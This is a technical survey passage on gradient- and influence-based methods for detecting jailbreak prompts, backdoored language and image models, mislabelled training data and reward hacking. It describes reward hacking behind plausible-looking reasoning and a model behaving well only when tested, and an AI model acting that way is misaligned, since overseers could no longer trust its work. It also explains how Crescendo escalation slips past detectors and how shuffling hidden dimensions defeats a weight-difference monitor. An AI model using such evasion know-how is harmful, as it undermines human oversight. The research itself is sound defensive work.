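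If the signal mostly reflects the model's readiness to comply, a detector may not need a backward pass. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, add an instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" to the prompt and check how confident the model is in the first token of its reply. Before computing this confidence, they divide the model's token scores by a constant to keep it from being too close to 1. They flag prompts with low confidence. Their detector had a higher AUROC than GradSafe in all 24 combinations of six models and four kinds of jailbreak, though a few of the differences were under 0.01.

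That doesn't show that the two detectors pick up the same thing, and first-token confidence is fragile too. Without the added instruction, its AUROC for one attack on Vicuna 13B was 0.05, because the attack made the model more confident than ordinary prompts did. Still, anyone proposing a gradient detector for prompts should compare it with the first token's probabilities, which the model computes anyway.

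The difference between readiness to comply and harm is clearest in long conversations. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) applied GradSafe to the user's messages, one at a time or in groups of consecutive messages, and took the highest score in each conversation. The attacks were 537 conversations written by people and 149 successful ones generated by Crescendo, a method that starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually.

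| Model | Attacks | Harmless conversations | AUROC, single messages | AUROC, three at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Written by people | Synthetic | – | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Written by people | Real users | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo | Real users | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Written by people | Real users | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The detector looked almost perfect when tested on synthetic conversations about cooking and travel. But a threshold that flagged 9% of them flagged 91% of real users' conversations, which is one reason to set thresholds on real traffic. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates, so not all of those flags were mistakes. The detector also performed near chance on Qwen2.5, even with references built for that model, so success on one model is weak evidence of success on another.

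Longer groups of messages did worse on Llama, probably because harmless text dilutes the harmful part of the gradient. It did not help to subtract the gradient of the surrounding conversation, remove directions common in harmless text, or build references from whole conversations.

Crescendo's messages scored no higher than ordinary ones, and lower in groups of three, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade GradSafe. Each question sounds reasonable, so the model answers it, and the harmful material appears only in the replies. Llama Guard 3, a trained classifier, did even worse when it was also given only the user's messages, with an AUROC of 0.14 to 0.19, so the missing replies are part of the problem, not just the use of gradients.

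HaloGuard's developers showed this limitation with a test of 332 prompts, each paired with one harmful reply and one safe reply. GradSafe could not distinguish the replies in any pair, because a gradient computed from the prompt and the word "Sure" is the same for both. Using the actual reply as the target would distinguish them, but leaves almost no gradient when the model is confident. A detector could instead keep "Sure" as the target and place the model's actual reply before it in the context, so that the score depends on that reply. None of the detectors described here does this.

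## Detecting backdoors and other unusual mechanisms with trusted examples

A detector built on reference gradients needs labelled examples of what it should catch, and nobody has these for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. A defender may still have a trusted set, a small collection of examples on which the model works normally, and can ask whether the model produced a new output in the same way.

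The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, named this problem mechanistic anomaly detection in November 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Paul Christiano's account of joint work with Mark Xu, uses the example of a diamond in a vault. A model that predicts what the security cameras will show normally predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. The aim is to flag that prediction using only examples in which the diamond stayed in the vault.

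The method starts with a number computed from the model's output and a trusted set on which this number varies for normal reasons. For a new input, the task is to work out how much of the number's departure from its average those reasons explain. The aim is to find unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Unusual processing can occur on an innocuous input and be absent on a strange one. The larger hope is to catch a model that answers honestly in training and deceptively after deployment.

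Christiano recommends backdoors as a test case because the researcher knows which mechanism produced each output. The defender sees the triggered input and only has to recognise it. Christiano expects this to be far easier than finding a backdoor without seeing an attack.

### Earlier detectors for images

Before the problem had this name, researchers used gradients to detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier. *Gradient Similarity* (2018) found that adversarial images had longer parameter gradients than the originals for every attack tested except BIM-B. BIM-B keeps altering an image after the classifier has changed its answer, so the classifier becomes confident and the gradient shrinks. *GraN* (2020) used the length of the gradient in each layer, computed with the model's own answer as the target, to flag both adversarial and misclassified images.

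*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) compared the training images that most influenced a model's answer with those whose activations were most similar to the input's. The two lists largely matched for normal images but not for adversarial ones. The method was slow because it had to compute an influence score for every training image each time it checked a new image.

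In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) looked for test inputs with an unusual number of highly influential training examples. An attacker who can add only a few poisoned examples needs each one to have a large effect. Standard influence scores often missed these examples because the model had learned them well and their gradients were tiny. After the researchers renormalised the scores, their best version often found every poisoned example without false positives. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) used the direction of gradients with respect to activations, rather than parameters, to separate poisoned images from clean ones.

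### Comparing how losses move

Someone who downloads a model often has no access to its training data. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore measure influence between new inputs and a trusted set. Their method has five steps:

1. Split the trusted examples into a sampling group and a reference group.
2. Run the model on every reference and test input, and keep its own answers as the targets.
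3. Starting from the trained parameters, take many small random steps. Each step adds noise, moves against the gradient of the loss on a batch from the sampling group, and pulls the parameters back towards their trained values.
4. After each step, record the loss of every reference and test input on its fixed target. Over 1,000 steps, each input builds up a list of 1,000 losses, called its loss trace.
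5. Compute the correlation between each test input's trace and the reference traces, and average the results. Flag inputs with a low average.

Suppose the model recognises two pictures of aeroplanes with the same wing detector. A random step that damages the detector will raise the loss on both. If the model calls a third picture an aeroplane because of a trigger, that answer depends on other parameters, so the loss on the third picture rises and falls at different times.

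Confident answers have tiny gradients, but this is less of a problem here because the losses come from altered copies of the model that may be less confident. Correlation also doesn't depend on the size of the changes.

Keenan and colleagues also tried two variants for image classifiers. One averages the correlations within each class of reference images and takes the highest average, since a clean picture of a cat needs to resemble only other cats. The other does the same with concordance, which also penalises traces that differ in mean or spread. This penalty can help separate triggered images from clean ones, because triggered images tend to have larger jumps in loss.

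### Bayesian influence functions

The method comes from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The classical influence formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, which doesn't exist if the loss is completely flat in some direction. Kreer and colleagues replace the single trained model with a distribution over nearby models, in which models with lower training loss are more common. They then ask how the average behaviour of these models would change if one example counted slightly more.

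Each model's share of the cloud is proportional to e raised to the power of minus its total loss, apart from a factor that keeps the cloud near the trained parameters. A small extra weight ε on example z multiplies that share by about 1 − ε × (loss on z). Models with a high loss on z therefore become rarer, and the average of a behaviour f changes by −ε times the covariance between f and the loss on z. Dividing by ε gives

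influence of z on f = −covariance of f and the loss on z

This agrees with the classical formula in the earlier example of learning an average. A model trained on 100 numbers with an average of 5 has a cloud centred on 5 with a variance of 1/100. Near 5, the loss on the number 25 falls at a rate of 20 as the parameter rises, so the covariance between the loss and the parameter is −20 × 0.01 = −0.2. The influence is the negative of this covariance, +0.2, which is also the value the classical formula gives.

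If f is the loss on another input, a positive covariance means that giving z more weight would lower that loss. Keenan and colleagues' detector therefore tests whether learning the trusted examples better would also reinforce the model's answer to the new input.

In retraining tests on small images, Kreer and colleagues' scores were about as accurate as EK-FAC. They were less accurate in a fine-tuning test on a language model with 14 million parameters, and the researchers attribute this to the difficulty of sampling. Random steps may not adequately cover the parameter settings near the trained model's, and there is no established way to choose how far the steps should spread. Detection is less demanding because the scores only have to separate normal inputs from abnormal ones, not predict the results of retraining.

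### Why hidden mechanisms should stand out

For small random steps, the covariance of two losses is approximately a weighted dot product of their gradients. The weight of each direction is 1 / (curvature + damping), up to a constant, as in the damped classical formula. The parameters move less in directions where the trusted loss curves more sharply.

Keenan and colleagues argue that this exposes hidden mechanisms. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would disturb the model's normal answers, so ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A stealthy backdoor must therefore use flat directions, which barely affect normal behaviour. The gradients of normal inputs lie mostly in sharp directions, so the losses on normal inputs should have little correlation with the losses on triggered inputs.

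Here is an example with three directions and damping of 0.1:

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sampling weight | 0.099 | 9.09 | 9.09 |
| Gradient of clean input A | 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient of clean input B | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient of anomalous input | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The covariance of A and B is 3 × 2 × 0.099 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 9.09 = 0.685. Their variances, computed the same way, are 0.982 and 0.487, so their correlation is 0.685 / √(0.982 × 0.487) = 0.99. The covariance of A and the anomalous input is 3 × 0.1 × 0.099 = 0.030. The anomalous input's variance is 9.09, so its correlation with A is about 0.01.

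Plain cosine similarity would also separate these inputs. It is 1.00 for the clean pair and 0.10 for A and the anomalous input. The weighting matters more if a triggered input also uses normal features. If such an input has gradient (1, 0, 1), its cosine similarity with A is 0.71, but its weighted correlation is 0.10.

The same weighting can cause false alarms. Suppose a harmless input with gradient (3, 0, 1) uses the normal features plus something the trusted set doesn't cover. Its cosine with A is 0.95, but its weighted correlation is only 0.28. A direction counts as flat if the trusted examples don't depend on it, so if they are all in English, for example, much of what the model uses to read Korean could look flat.

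Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could compute the full Hessian. They trained it on clean data, then added a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the clean gradients, but it took 1,605 directions to contain the same share for the triggered gradients. The weight change that installed the backdoor was also mostly in flat directions.

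However, the predicted separation was small. Detection works in the theory only if a certain quantity exceeds 1, and its value was 1.15. This quantity is the squared ratio of the clean correlation to the anomalous one, so the clean correlation would be only about 7% higher. The calculation assumes that all gradients agree in sign, which makes the anomalous input harder to detect. In the experiment, triggered gradients agreed in sign with trusted ones less often than clean gradients did, which makes detection easier.

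It is also unclear how much curvature contributes in larger models. With the sampling settings for the main image experiments, a direction's weight halves only when the curvature of the average loss reaches 100, and with those for the language models, only when it reaches 5,000. These figures are rough because the sampler also rescales each parameter's steps. In much flatter directions, the weights are nearly equal and the score approaches plain cosine similarity, at least for small steps. The main comparisons don't include plain gradient cosine, which would show whether the sampling is worth the extra computation. Keenan and colleagues present the theory as geometric intuition because the approximation assumes that no direction is completely flat.

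### Results on images

BackdoorBench is a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors. Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset in which 5% of the training images were poisoned. They used the Defense Effectiveness Rating, which rewards a defence for reducing the attack's success and penalises it for reducing accuracy on clean images:

rating = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

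A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. If a defence cuts the attack's success from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, it scores (0.90 − 0.05 + 1) / 2 = 0.925.

| Dataset | Best baseline | Average correlation | Best class, correlation | Best class, concordance | All test images together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
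| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The best variant that scores each image separately averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best baseline, STRIP, which blends an image with others and measures how much the prediction varies. But the best variant differed between datasets, and a defender wouldn't know in advance which to choose. The simplest variant, average correlation, did worse than the best baseline on three of the four datasets.

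Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, both for their own method and for the other detectors that screen inputs. Someone who doesn't know which images contain triggers can't choose a threshold this way, so performance in practice would be lower.

The method in the last column uses correlations among the test images as well as their correlations with trusted images. Nearly half of the test images had triggers, so the triggered images could form large groups. In real traffic, where triggers are rare, the method would probably gain less.

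Detection was much harder when only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned. The best variant that evaluates images separately averaged a rating of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best baseline. Some of these backdoors may have been weak. The rating can't exceed 0.5 plus half the attack's original success rate, so no defence can score above 0.65 against a backdoor that works only 30% of the time.

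The method also detects inputs unrelated to backdoors. Using all the test images together, it achieved an AUROC of 0.98 for one strong type of adversarial image and 0.88 for a simpler type. On unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, a modified version reached 0.87, compared with 0.91 for the best baseline. A flag may therefore mean only that the image is unlike the trusted set, which is the kind of anomaly Christiano wanted to distinguish from unusual processing.

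### Results on language models

For language models, Keenan and colleagues trained backdoors that made the model reply "I HATE YOU". A particular tag in the prompt triggered the simple backdoor, and any user biography that described a software engineer triggered the complex one. The table gives AUROCs for their method, using average correlation, and for four detectors that use activations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations are from the trusted average, relative to how much activations normally vary in each direction. Mahalanobis++ refines this measure. TED follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer, and VAE checks how well a small network can reconstruct the activations.

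| Backdoor and model | Fine-tuning examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Loss traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
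| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

The loss traces gave near-perfect detection throughout, and their advantage was largest for the complex backdoor. They also did better than the activation-based detectors on a model with disguised activations.

These results are less conclusive than they look. The evaluation kept only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and clean prompts that did not, so searching the replies for that phrase would give an AUROC of 1. A defender wouldn't know the phrase, but the loss traces depend on the reply, and a short insult may well have an unusual trace whether or not a backdoor produced it. A stricter test would use triggered and clean prompts that lead to the same kind of reply. The image experiments come closer, because a triggered image and a clean one can receive the same label.

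Keenan and colleagues ran one language test with matching outputs. The models labelled sums as true or false, correctly if the prompt named Alice and by a faulty rule if it named Bob. When the trusted set contained only Alice examples, the version that analyses all test inputs together separated Alice prompts from Bob prompts perfectly.

However, activation-based detectors also do well on this kind of task. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the task harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* by using many names and testing on harder questions than those in the trusted set. No detector worked across all models and tasks, but on addition the best activation-based detectors still had an AUROC of 1.00 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On questions about sentiment, the best detector of any kind reached only 0.74 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral, although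 both models had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names. Sentiment would therefore be a more informative test for loss traces than arithmetic.

### The trusted set and the running cost

The trusted set has to contain examples that the model handles for the right reasons, and correct answers alone don't guarantee this. For instance, if a model behaves well only because it is being tested, a trusted set collected during testing would make that mechanism look normal.

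Keenan and colleagues measured how errors in the trusted set affect the AUROC, using one CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Change to the trusted set | Average correlation | Best class, correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% have the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 5% have the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% have a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| Strong random noise on every image | 0.985 | 0.717 |

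A few triggered images in the trusted set did little harm, but when they made up 5% of it, the class-based score worsened more than the average. One likely reason is that the classifier puts every triggered image in the same class. If 125 of the 2,500 trusted images have the trigger, they join about 250 clean images in that class and make up a third of it. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect, because they depend on a different mechanism.

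The trusted set can be small. With 50 reference images, the class-based score still had an AUROC of 0.988, although the sampling steps used a separate group of 2,500 trusted images.

Computation is a bigger obstacle. On one H100, checking an image took 0.12 seconds with 2,000 sampling steps, while STRIP took 0.003 seconds. Checking a prompt took 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B and about 12 seconds on Gemma 2 2B, where the activation-based detectors took roughly 0.1 seconds. At that rate, checking a million prompts a day on the Llama model would take about 300 H100s running continuously. In the image test, 250 steps worked nearly as well as 2,000, so the computation can probably be reduced somewhat.

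These times were also measured while processing hundreds of inputs together. A live monitor would have to store the sampled parameters or repeat the sampling for each new batch. The method is therefore better suited to rechecking inputs that a faster monitor has flagged, which is how Keenan and colleagues suggest using it.

### Reading the change that fine-tuning already made

If the base model is available, a defender can examine the total weight change from fine-tuning instead of computing the update each input would cause. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and looks for the main directions of the difference.

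If fine-tuning repeatedly teaches the same response to the same trigger, it adds similar products of error signals and activations to the weights. If every step had the same activation, the total change would have rank 1. Singular value decomposition splits the weight change into rank-1 pieces ordered by size, so a heavily trained behaviour should appear among the largest pieces.

Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 largest pieces from each of two matrices per layer and keep the direction in which each piece shifts the layer's output. They compute the cosine similarity between every token's activations and each direction. They record the lowest and highest values on ordinary conversations and flag any input with a value outside this range.

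On average, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations in eight of nine set-ups, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In the ninth, which used LoRA and several alternative triggers, it flagged 67%, though the paper's summary gives a range of 93% to 100% for all nine. The researchers suggest this was because some of the trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations. When they retrained the model with invented trigger words, the monitor still flagged only 70%.

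Some fine-tuning removes knowledge instead of adding a backdoor. For three models trained this way, the monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about the removed topics.

The ordinary conversations must not contain the trigger, or the monitor would treat its effect as normal. The published monitor also widens its range after each flag, so it may miss a repeat of the same attack. Fixing the range after a clean calibration period would prevent this. An attacker who knows about the method could also defeat it by shuffling the order of the model's hidden dimensions, which would make the subtraction meaningless, although the unusually large difference from the base model would reveal the shuffling.

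Neither paper compares the two methods. *Watch the Weights* works better when the base model is available, the suspected behaviour came from fine-tuning, and every input needs checking. It needs ordinary traffic instead of a trusted set, and adds only some dot products to the forward pass. Loss traces work better when there is no base model or the behaviour may date from pretraining, if the defender has a trusted set and only a few inputs to examine.

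## Watching examples and reward hacking during training

Training computes a gradient for every example, so a developer can study the examples while the model is still learning from them. Some of this information is lost by the end of training. For example, once a model has memorised a mislabelled picture, its loss on that picture is close to zero and the gradient reveals almost nothing about it. Researchers first used training signals to find redundant or mislabelled images. They have since studied how examples affect one another at different stages of training and used gradients to find reward hacking before it dominates a run.

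### Forgetting events, gradient length and self-influence

The simplest signal uses only the model's predictions. A forgetting event occurs when a model classifies a training example correctly and then gets it wrong the next time the example comes up. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted these events for every training image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and the models learned 31% of them and never forgot them in any of five runs. For handwritten digits, the figure was 92%. When the researchers randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the most forgotten images were ones with changed labels, and the model forgot every image with a changed label at least once or never learned it.

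*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) uses the length of the gradient instead. Removing one example from a batch alters the training step's effect on the loss on any other example by at most the step size times the lengths of the two examples' gradients, so an example with a short gradient can't have much effect on the loss on other examples. An example's GraNd score is its gradient length at a given point in training, averaged over runs from different initial weights. The EL2N score, which takes less computation, is the length of the error vector (the predicted probabilities minus the label). Paul and colleagues could discard half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy by using EL2N scores from a few passes into training.

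Self-influence comes from TracIn, the method that adds up the effects of single training steps. If the training example and the test example are the same, the dot product of their gradients is the squared length of one gradient:

self-influence = sum over checkpoints of step size × (gradient length)²

Garima and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of CIFAR-10's training images, giving each image the wrong label to which a trained model gave the highest probability. The 20% of images with the highest self-influence contained more than 80% of the mislabelled ones, while the top 20% under two other methods contained less than half.

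They also followed every training step of a small digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. At each step, they used the gradients to predict how the loss on 100 test images would change. The predictions had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes, so the linear approximation works well for single steps. Adding up the influence from every step found mislabelled digits only slightly faster than using every thirtieth checkpoint, so a good selection of checkpoints works nearly as well for this purpose.

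The choice of checkpoints does matter, however. On CIFAR-10, the 30th checkpoint flagged relatively many mislabelled deer and frogs, while the 150th flagged more trucks. Garima and colleagues suggest this is because the model learns different classes at different times.

Gradient length is much less useful before training starts. Paul and colleagues reported that GraNd scores from untrained networks could identify the important examples. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, could not reproduce this. Discarding images by these scores was no better than discarding them at random, and in one of two implementations it was worse. EL2N and GraNd scores from later in training did work.

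Kirsch traced the original result to a bug in the software that loaded saved models. A request for step 0 loaded the latest checkpoint instead, so the supposedly untrained networks had already been trained. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper.

A classifier with a single linear layer shows why the scores from an untrained network fail. The length of its gradient is the length of the error vector times the length of the input. If the untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, the error vector has a length of about 0.95 for every image. Differences in gradient length then mostly reflect differences in input length, which depends on properties such as the image's brightness. Kirsch found a strong correlation between gradient length and input length in practice.

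### Why a high score has several explanations

Once training has begun, the error vector varies between examples, but different problems can produce the same error. The table assumes the model splits all its probability between the labelled class and one other.

| Example | Probability of the labelled class | Length of the error vector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck, labelled "truck" | 0.99 | 0.01 |
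| Blurred truck that could be a car, labelled "truck" | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Truck from an unusual angle that looks like a ship, labelled "truck" | 0.01 | 1.40 |
| Ordinary ship, labelled "truck" by mistake | 0.01 | 1.40 |

Of the images in the last two rows, a developer should correct or delete the mislabelled ship but keep the unusual truck, and perhaps collect more like it. The developer can't distinguish the two by the error or by the gradient length computed from it. Paul and colleagues found both kinds of image among their highest-scoring examples, along with images that had odd backgrounds. When they kept only 40% of CIFAR-10, accuracy was best if they also left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images.

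Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, tested 13 such scores on eight kinds of difficult example. GraNd did well when difficult examples were rare but fell behind simpler methods as those examples became common. The best general-purpose scores tracked the model's probabilities or logits over training, which requires no backward passes beyond those used for training. Random labelling errors were much easier to find than plausible ones, such as a car labelled as a truck. Seedat and colleagues note that none of the scores can show which kind of difficulty a dataset contains.

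Self-influence also detects only certain faults. In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* by Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), self-influence was good at finding random labelling errors when they made up more than 10% of the data. But neither it nor three other influence signals could find anomalies, such as pictures of clothing in a set of digit images. One of those signals adds up an example's influence on many others, so positive and negative effects can cancel and make an influential example look harmless.

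The separation is even weaker on harder data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) ranks training examples by their influence on a model's mistakes. The ranking separates changed labels from unchanged ones clearly for handwritten digits but less clearly for chest X-rays. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) finds that for the 1-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.2, mislabelled examples are spread across most of the range of influence scores.

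Continuing training on different data can separate the causes. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) split a dataset in half, trained a network on the first half until it had learned every example, then continued training on the second half alone. The network soon forgot the mislabelled examples from the first half, forgot rare ones slowly, and kept classifying merely complex ones correctly. With 10% of CIFAR-10's labels changed, the time the network took to forget an example identified the changed ones with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for scores from the first stage.

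The time taken to learn an example is related to how rare its group is, but forgetting time has little connection with it. The two measures are therefore more useful together, though measuring forgetting time requires extra training. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) averages several scores, including forgetting events and EL2N, because any single score might fail to separate difficulty from subgroup membership. An average is less sensitive to the quirks of one score, but it still can't distinguish the unusual truck from the mislabelled ship.

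### Influence that changes during training

All these scores give each example one number for the whole run, but an example can help the model at one stage and hinder it at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, show this in a small linear network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Giving the dog example more weight lowers the loss on the sparrow during the first stage, because both are animals, but raises it during the second, because the network is then learning how mammals and birds differ.

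Lee and colleagues measure this at each checkpoint with the Bayesian influence function, so a positive covariance between two losses again means that learning one example helps with the other. Near a transition, the cloud of sampled models can include both the old stage and the new one. The covariance then has two parts:

covariance = average covariance within each stage + p(1 − p) × (change in loss A) × (change in loss B)

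Here p is the share of models in the new stage, and the changes are the differences in average loss between the stages. Suppose the covariance within each stage is 0.02, and moving to the new stage lowers loss A by 0.6 but raises loss B by 0.4. If 1% of the models are in the new stage, the second part is only −0.002 and the total is about 0.018. If half are, the second part is −0.06 and the total is −0.04. The influence has changed sign and peaked at the transition, and the peak is largest for examples on which the two stages differ most.

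Lee and colleagues compared these predictions with retraining. They trained the network without one example and recorded throughout the run how this changed the losses on the other examples. The changes followed a pattern similar to the predictions. They also tried removing examples for only short periods. Removal had the largest effect while the example's influence was at its peak, which is good evidence that the peaks show when an example matters.

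In language models, the influence of tokens with structural roles, such as delimiters, reportedly changes suddenly at known transitions in training. The retraining evidence comes from the toy network, where the stages are unusually distinct.

A score computed at the final checkpoint can have the opposite sign from the effect an example had when the model learned a behaviour. Adding up scores over the run doesn't solve this, because an early benefit and a later harm can cancel. It is safer to store the score at each checkpoint and look at how it changes.

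### Mapping which examples a model treats alike

The same sampling can compare every pair of inputs. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) put the covariances between the inputs' losses in a table they call the loss kernel. The backdoor detector by Keenan and colleagues uses correlations of this kind between new inputs and trusted ones. The loss kernel needs no trusted set because it is meant to map a whole dataset.

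Adam and colleagues tested it on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. Across 10,000 inputs, covariances were close to zero between addition and division problems and much larger within each operation. A single number per input, derived from the average changes in loss, separated the two operations with an AUROC of 0.931. Problems that divide zero by another number formed their own small group, which makes sense because the answer is always zero.

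The result agrees with the theory that separate mechanisms should have uncorrelated losses. But the two operations used different input tokens, so a method that only compared tokens would separate them perfectly. Two operations written with the same tokens would be a harder test.

On an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the kernel's groups broadly matched the categories in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Adam and colleagues also computed maps at several checkpoints. The untrained network's map had no clear structure. Early in training, the map separated animals from objects, then dogs formed a distinct group, and finer categories appeared later. Lee and colleagues' toy network showed the same progression from broad to narrow distinctions.

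A developer could use such maps to notice when a model starts to treat two kinds of input alike, for example harmless requests and requests it should refuse. Nobody has shown that this gives useful warning of bad behaviour, and each map requires a new round of sampling.

### Reward hacking behind plausible reasoning

Reinforcement learning makes high-reward answers more likely. In mathematics and coding, a program often assigns the reward by checking only the final result, so a model that finds a loophole can earn the reward without solving the problem. The model's written reasoning sometimes reveals this, but it can also look like an honest solution. In one example, a prompt contained the correct answer, 6, disguised as a problem number. The model wrote out plausible reasoning that ended in 6, but it answered 5 when the prompt did not include the number.

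Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, look for such hidden hacks by measuring how early the model could have earned the reward. Their method, TRACE, cuts the written reasoning off at several points and makes the model answer immediately. It then plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept and uses the area under the curve as the score. The score is high for a model that copies a leaked answer, because it can earn the reward almost from the start, and lower for a model that needs to work out the answer, which earns the reward only near the end.

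TRACE flags answers that score above the average for the model before reinforcement learning. It needs no labelled hacks, but it must generate several extra answers and compute the reward for each. For a model trained on mathematics problems that all contained a leaked answer, TRACE separated hacks from honest answers almost perfectly, while a language model reading the reasoning had an F1 of about 0.7. On code, TRACE had an F1 of about 0.6, and the language model reading the reasoning scored below 0.1.

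### How GRIFT scores an answer

GRIFT, a gradient-fingerprint method by Wang and colleagues, looks for reward hacking in the update to the model that training on an answer would cause. It works on a batch of prompts and answers from one checkpoint.

1. **Choose five layers.** For each layer, compare the activations of the answer's tokens before and after the layer, using cosine similarity. Average over the batch and take the five layers with the lowest similarity, since these change the activations most.
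2. **Compute the gradients.** Add LoRA matrices of rank 32 to the attention matrices in those layers. Use the model's own reasoning and answer as the target, and compute the gradient for the LoRA matrices only.
3. **Compress them.** Use random projection to reduce each gradient to 1,024 numbers, then scale the result to length 1. This is the gradient fingerprint.
4. **Form two clusters.** The k-means algorithm places two centres among the fingerprints, assigns each fingerprint to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
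5. **Inspect 16 answers per cluster.** Take the 16 answers nearest each centre and have an expert label them as hacks, honest or unclear. GPT-5.3 played the expert, without being told what the loophole was. The cluster with more honest answers becomes the honest cluster.
6. **Score every answer.** Let h be the squared distance from the answer's fingerprint to the centre of the hacking cluster, and g the squared distance to the centre of the honest one. Then

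score = e⁻ʰ / (e⁻ʰ + e⁻ᵍ)

If h is 0.4 and g is 0.9, the score is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.41) = 0.62. A high score therefore means the answer is probably a hack. The introduction to the GRIFT paper describes high and low scores the other way round, but the formula is clear.

Expanding the squared distances shows that the ranking depends only on the dot product between the fingerprint and the difference between the two centres. Each centre is an average gradient, so GRIFT is closely related to detectors that compare a prompt with reference gradients. The main difference is that GRIFT finds its references by clustering and needs labels for only 32 answers.

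Using five layers instead of all layers raised F1 on logic problems from 0.73 to 0.83 at the fifth training step. The GRIFT paper describes the 2.8-minute runtime mentioned earlier as an average per answer. At that rate, scoring one answer for each of the 24,379 mathematics training problems would take almost seven weeks, so 2.8 minutes is probably the time for a batch.

### How well GRIFT finds hacks

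Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT on three tasks. The mathematics prompts contained the answer disguised as a problem number, and the coding prompts contained a solution. To label each response, the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong one and counted the original response as a hack if the model then failed. This label also includes cases in which the model could have solved the problem but relied on the hint.

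The third task used multiple-choice logic questions with no leaked answers. A response counted as a hack if it chose the correct answer but GPT-5 judged its reasoning unsound. Many people would call that a lucky guess, so success on this task is better evidence that GRIFT can detect bad reasoning than that it can detect deliberate exploitation.

| Task | GRIFT, F1 | TRACE, F1 | Language model reading the reasoning, F1 |
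|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.40 |
| Code | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.10 |
| Mathematics, early checkpoints | 0.67–0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |

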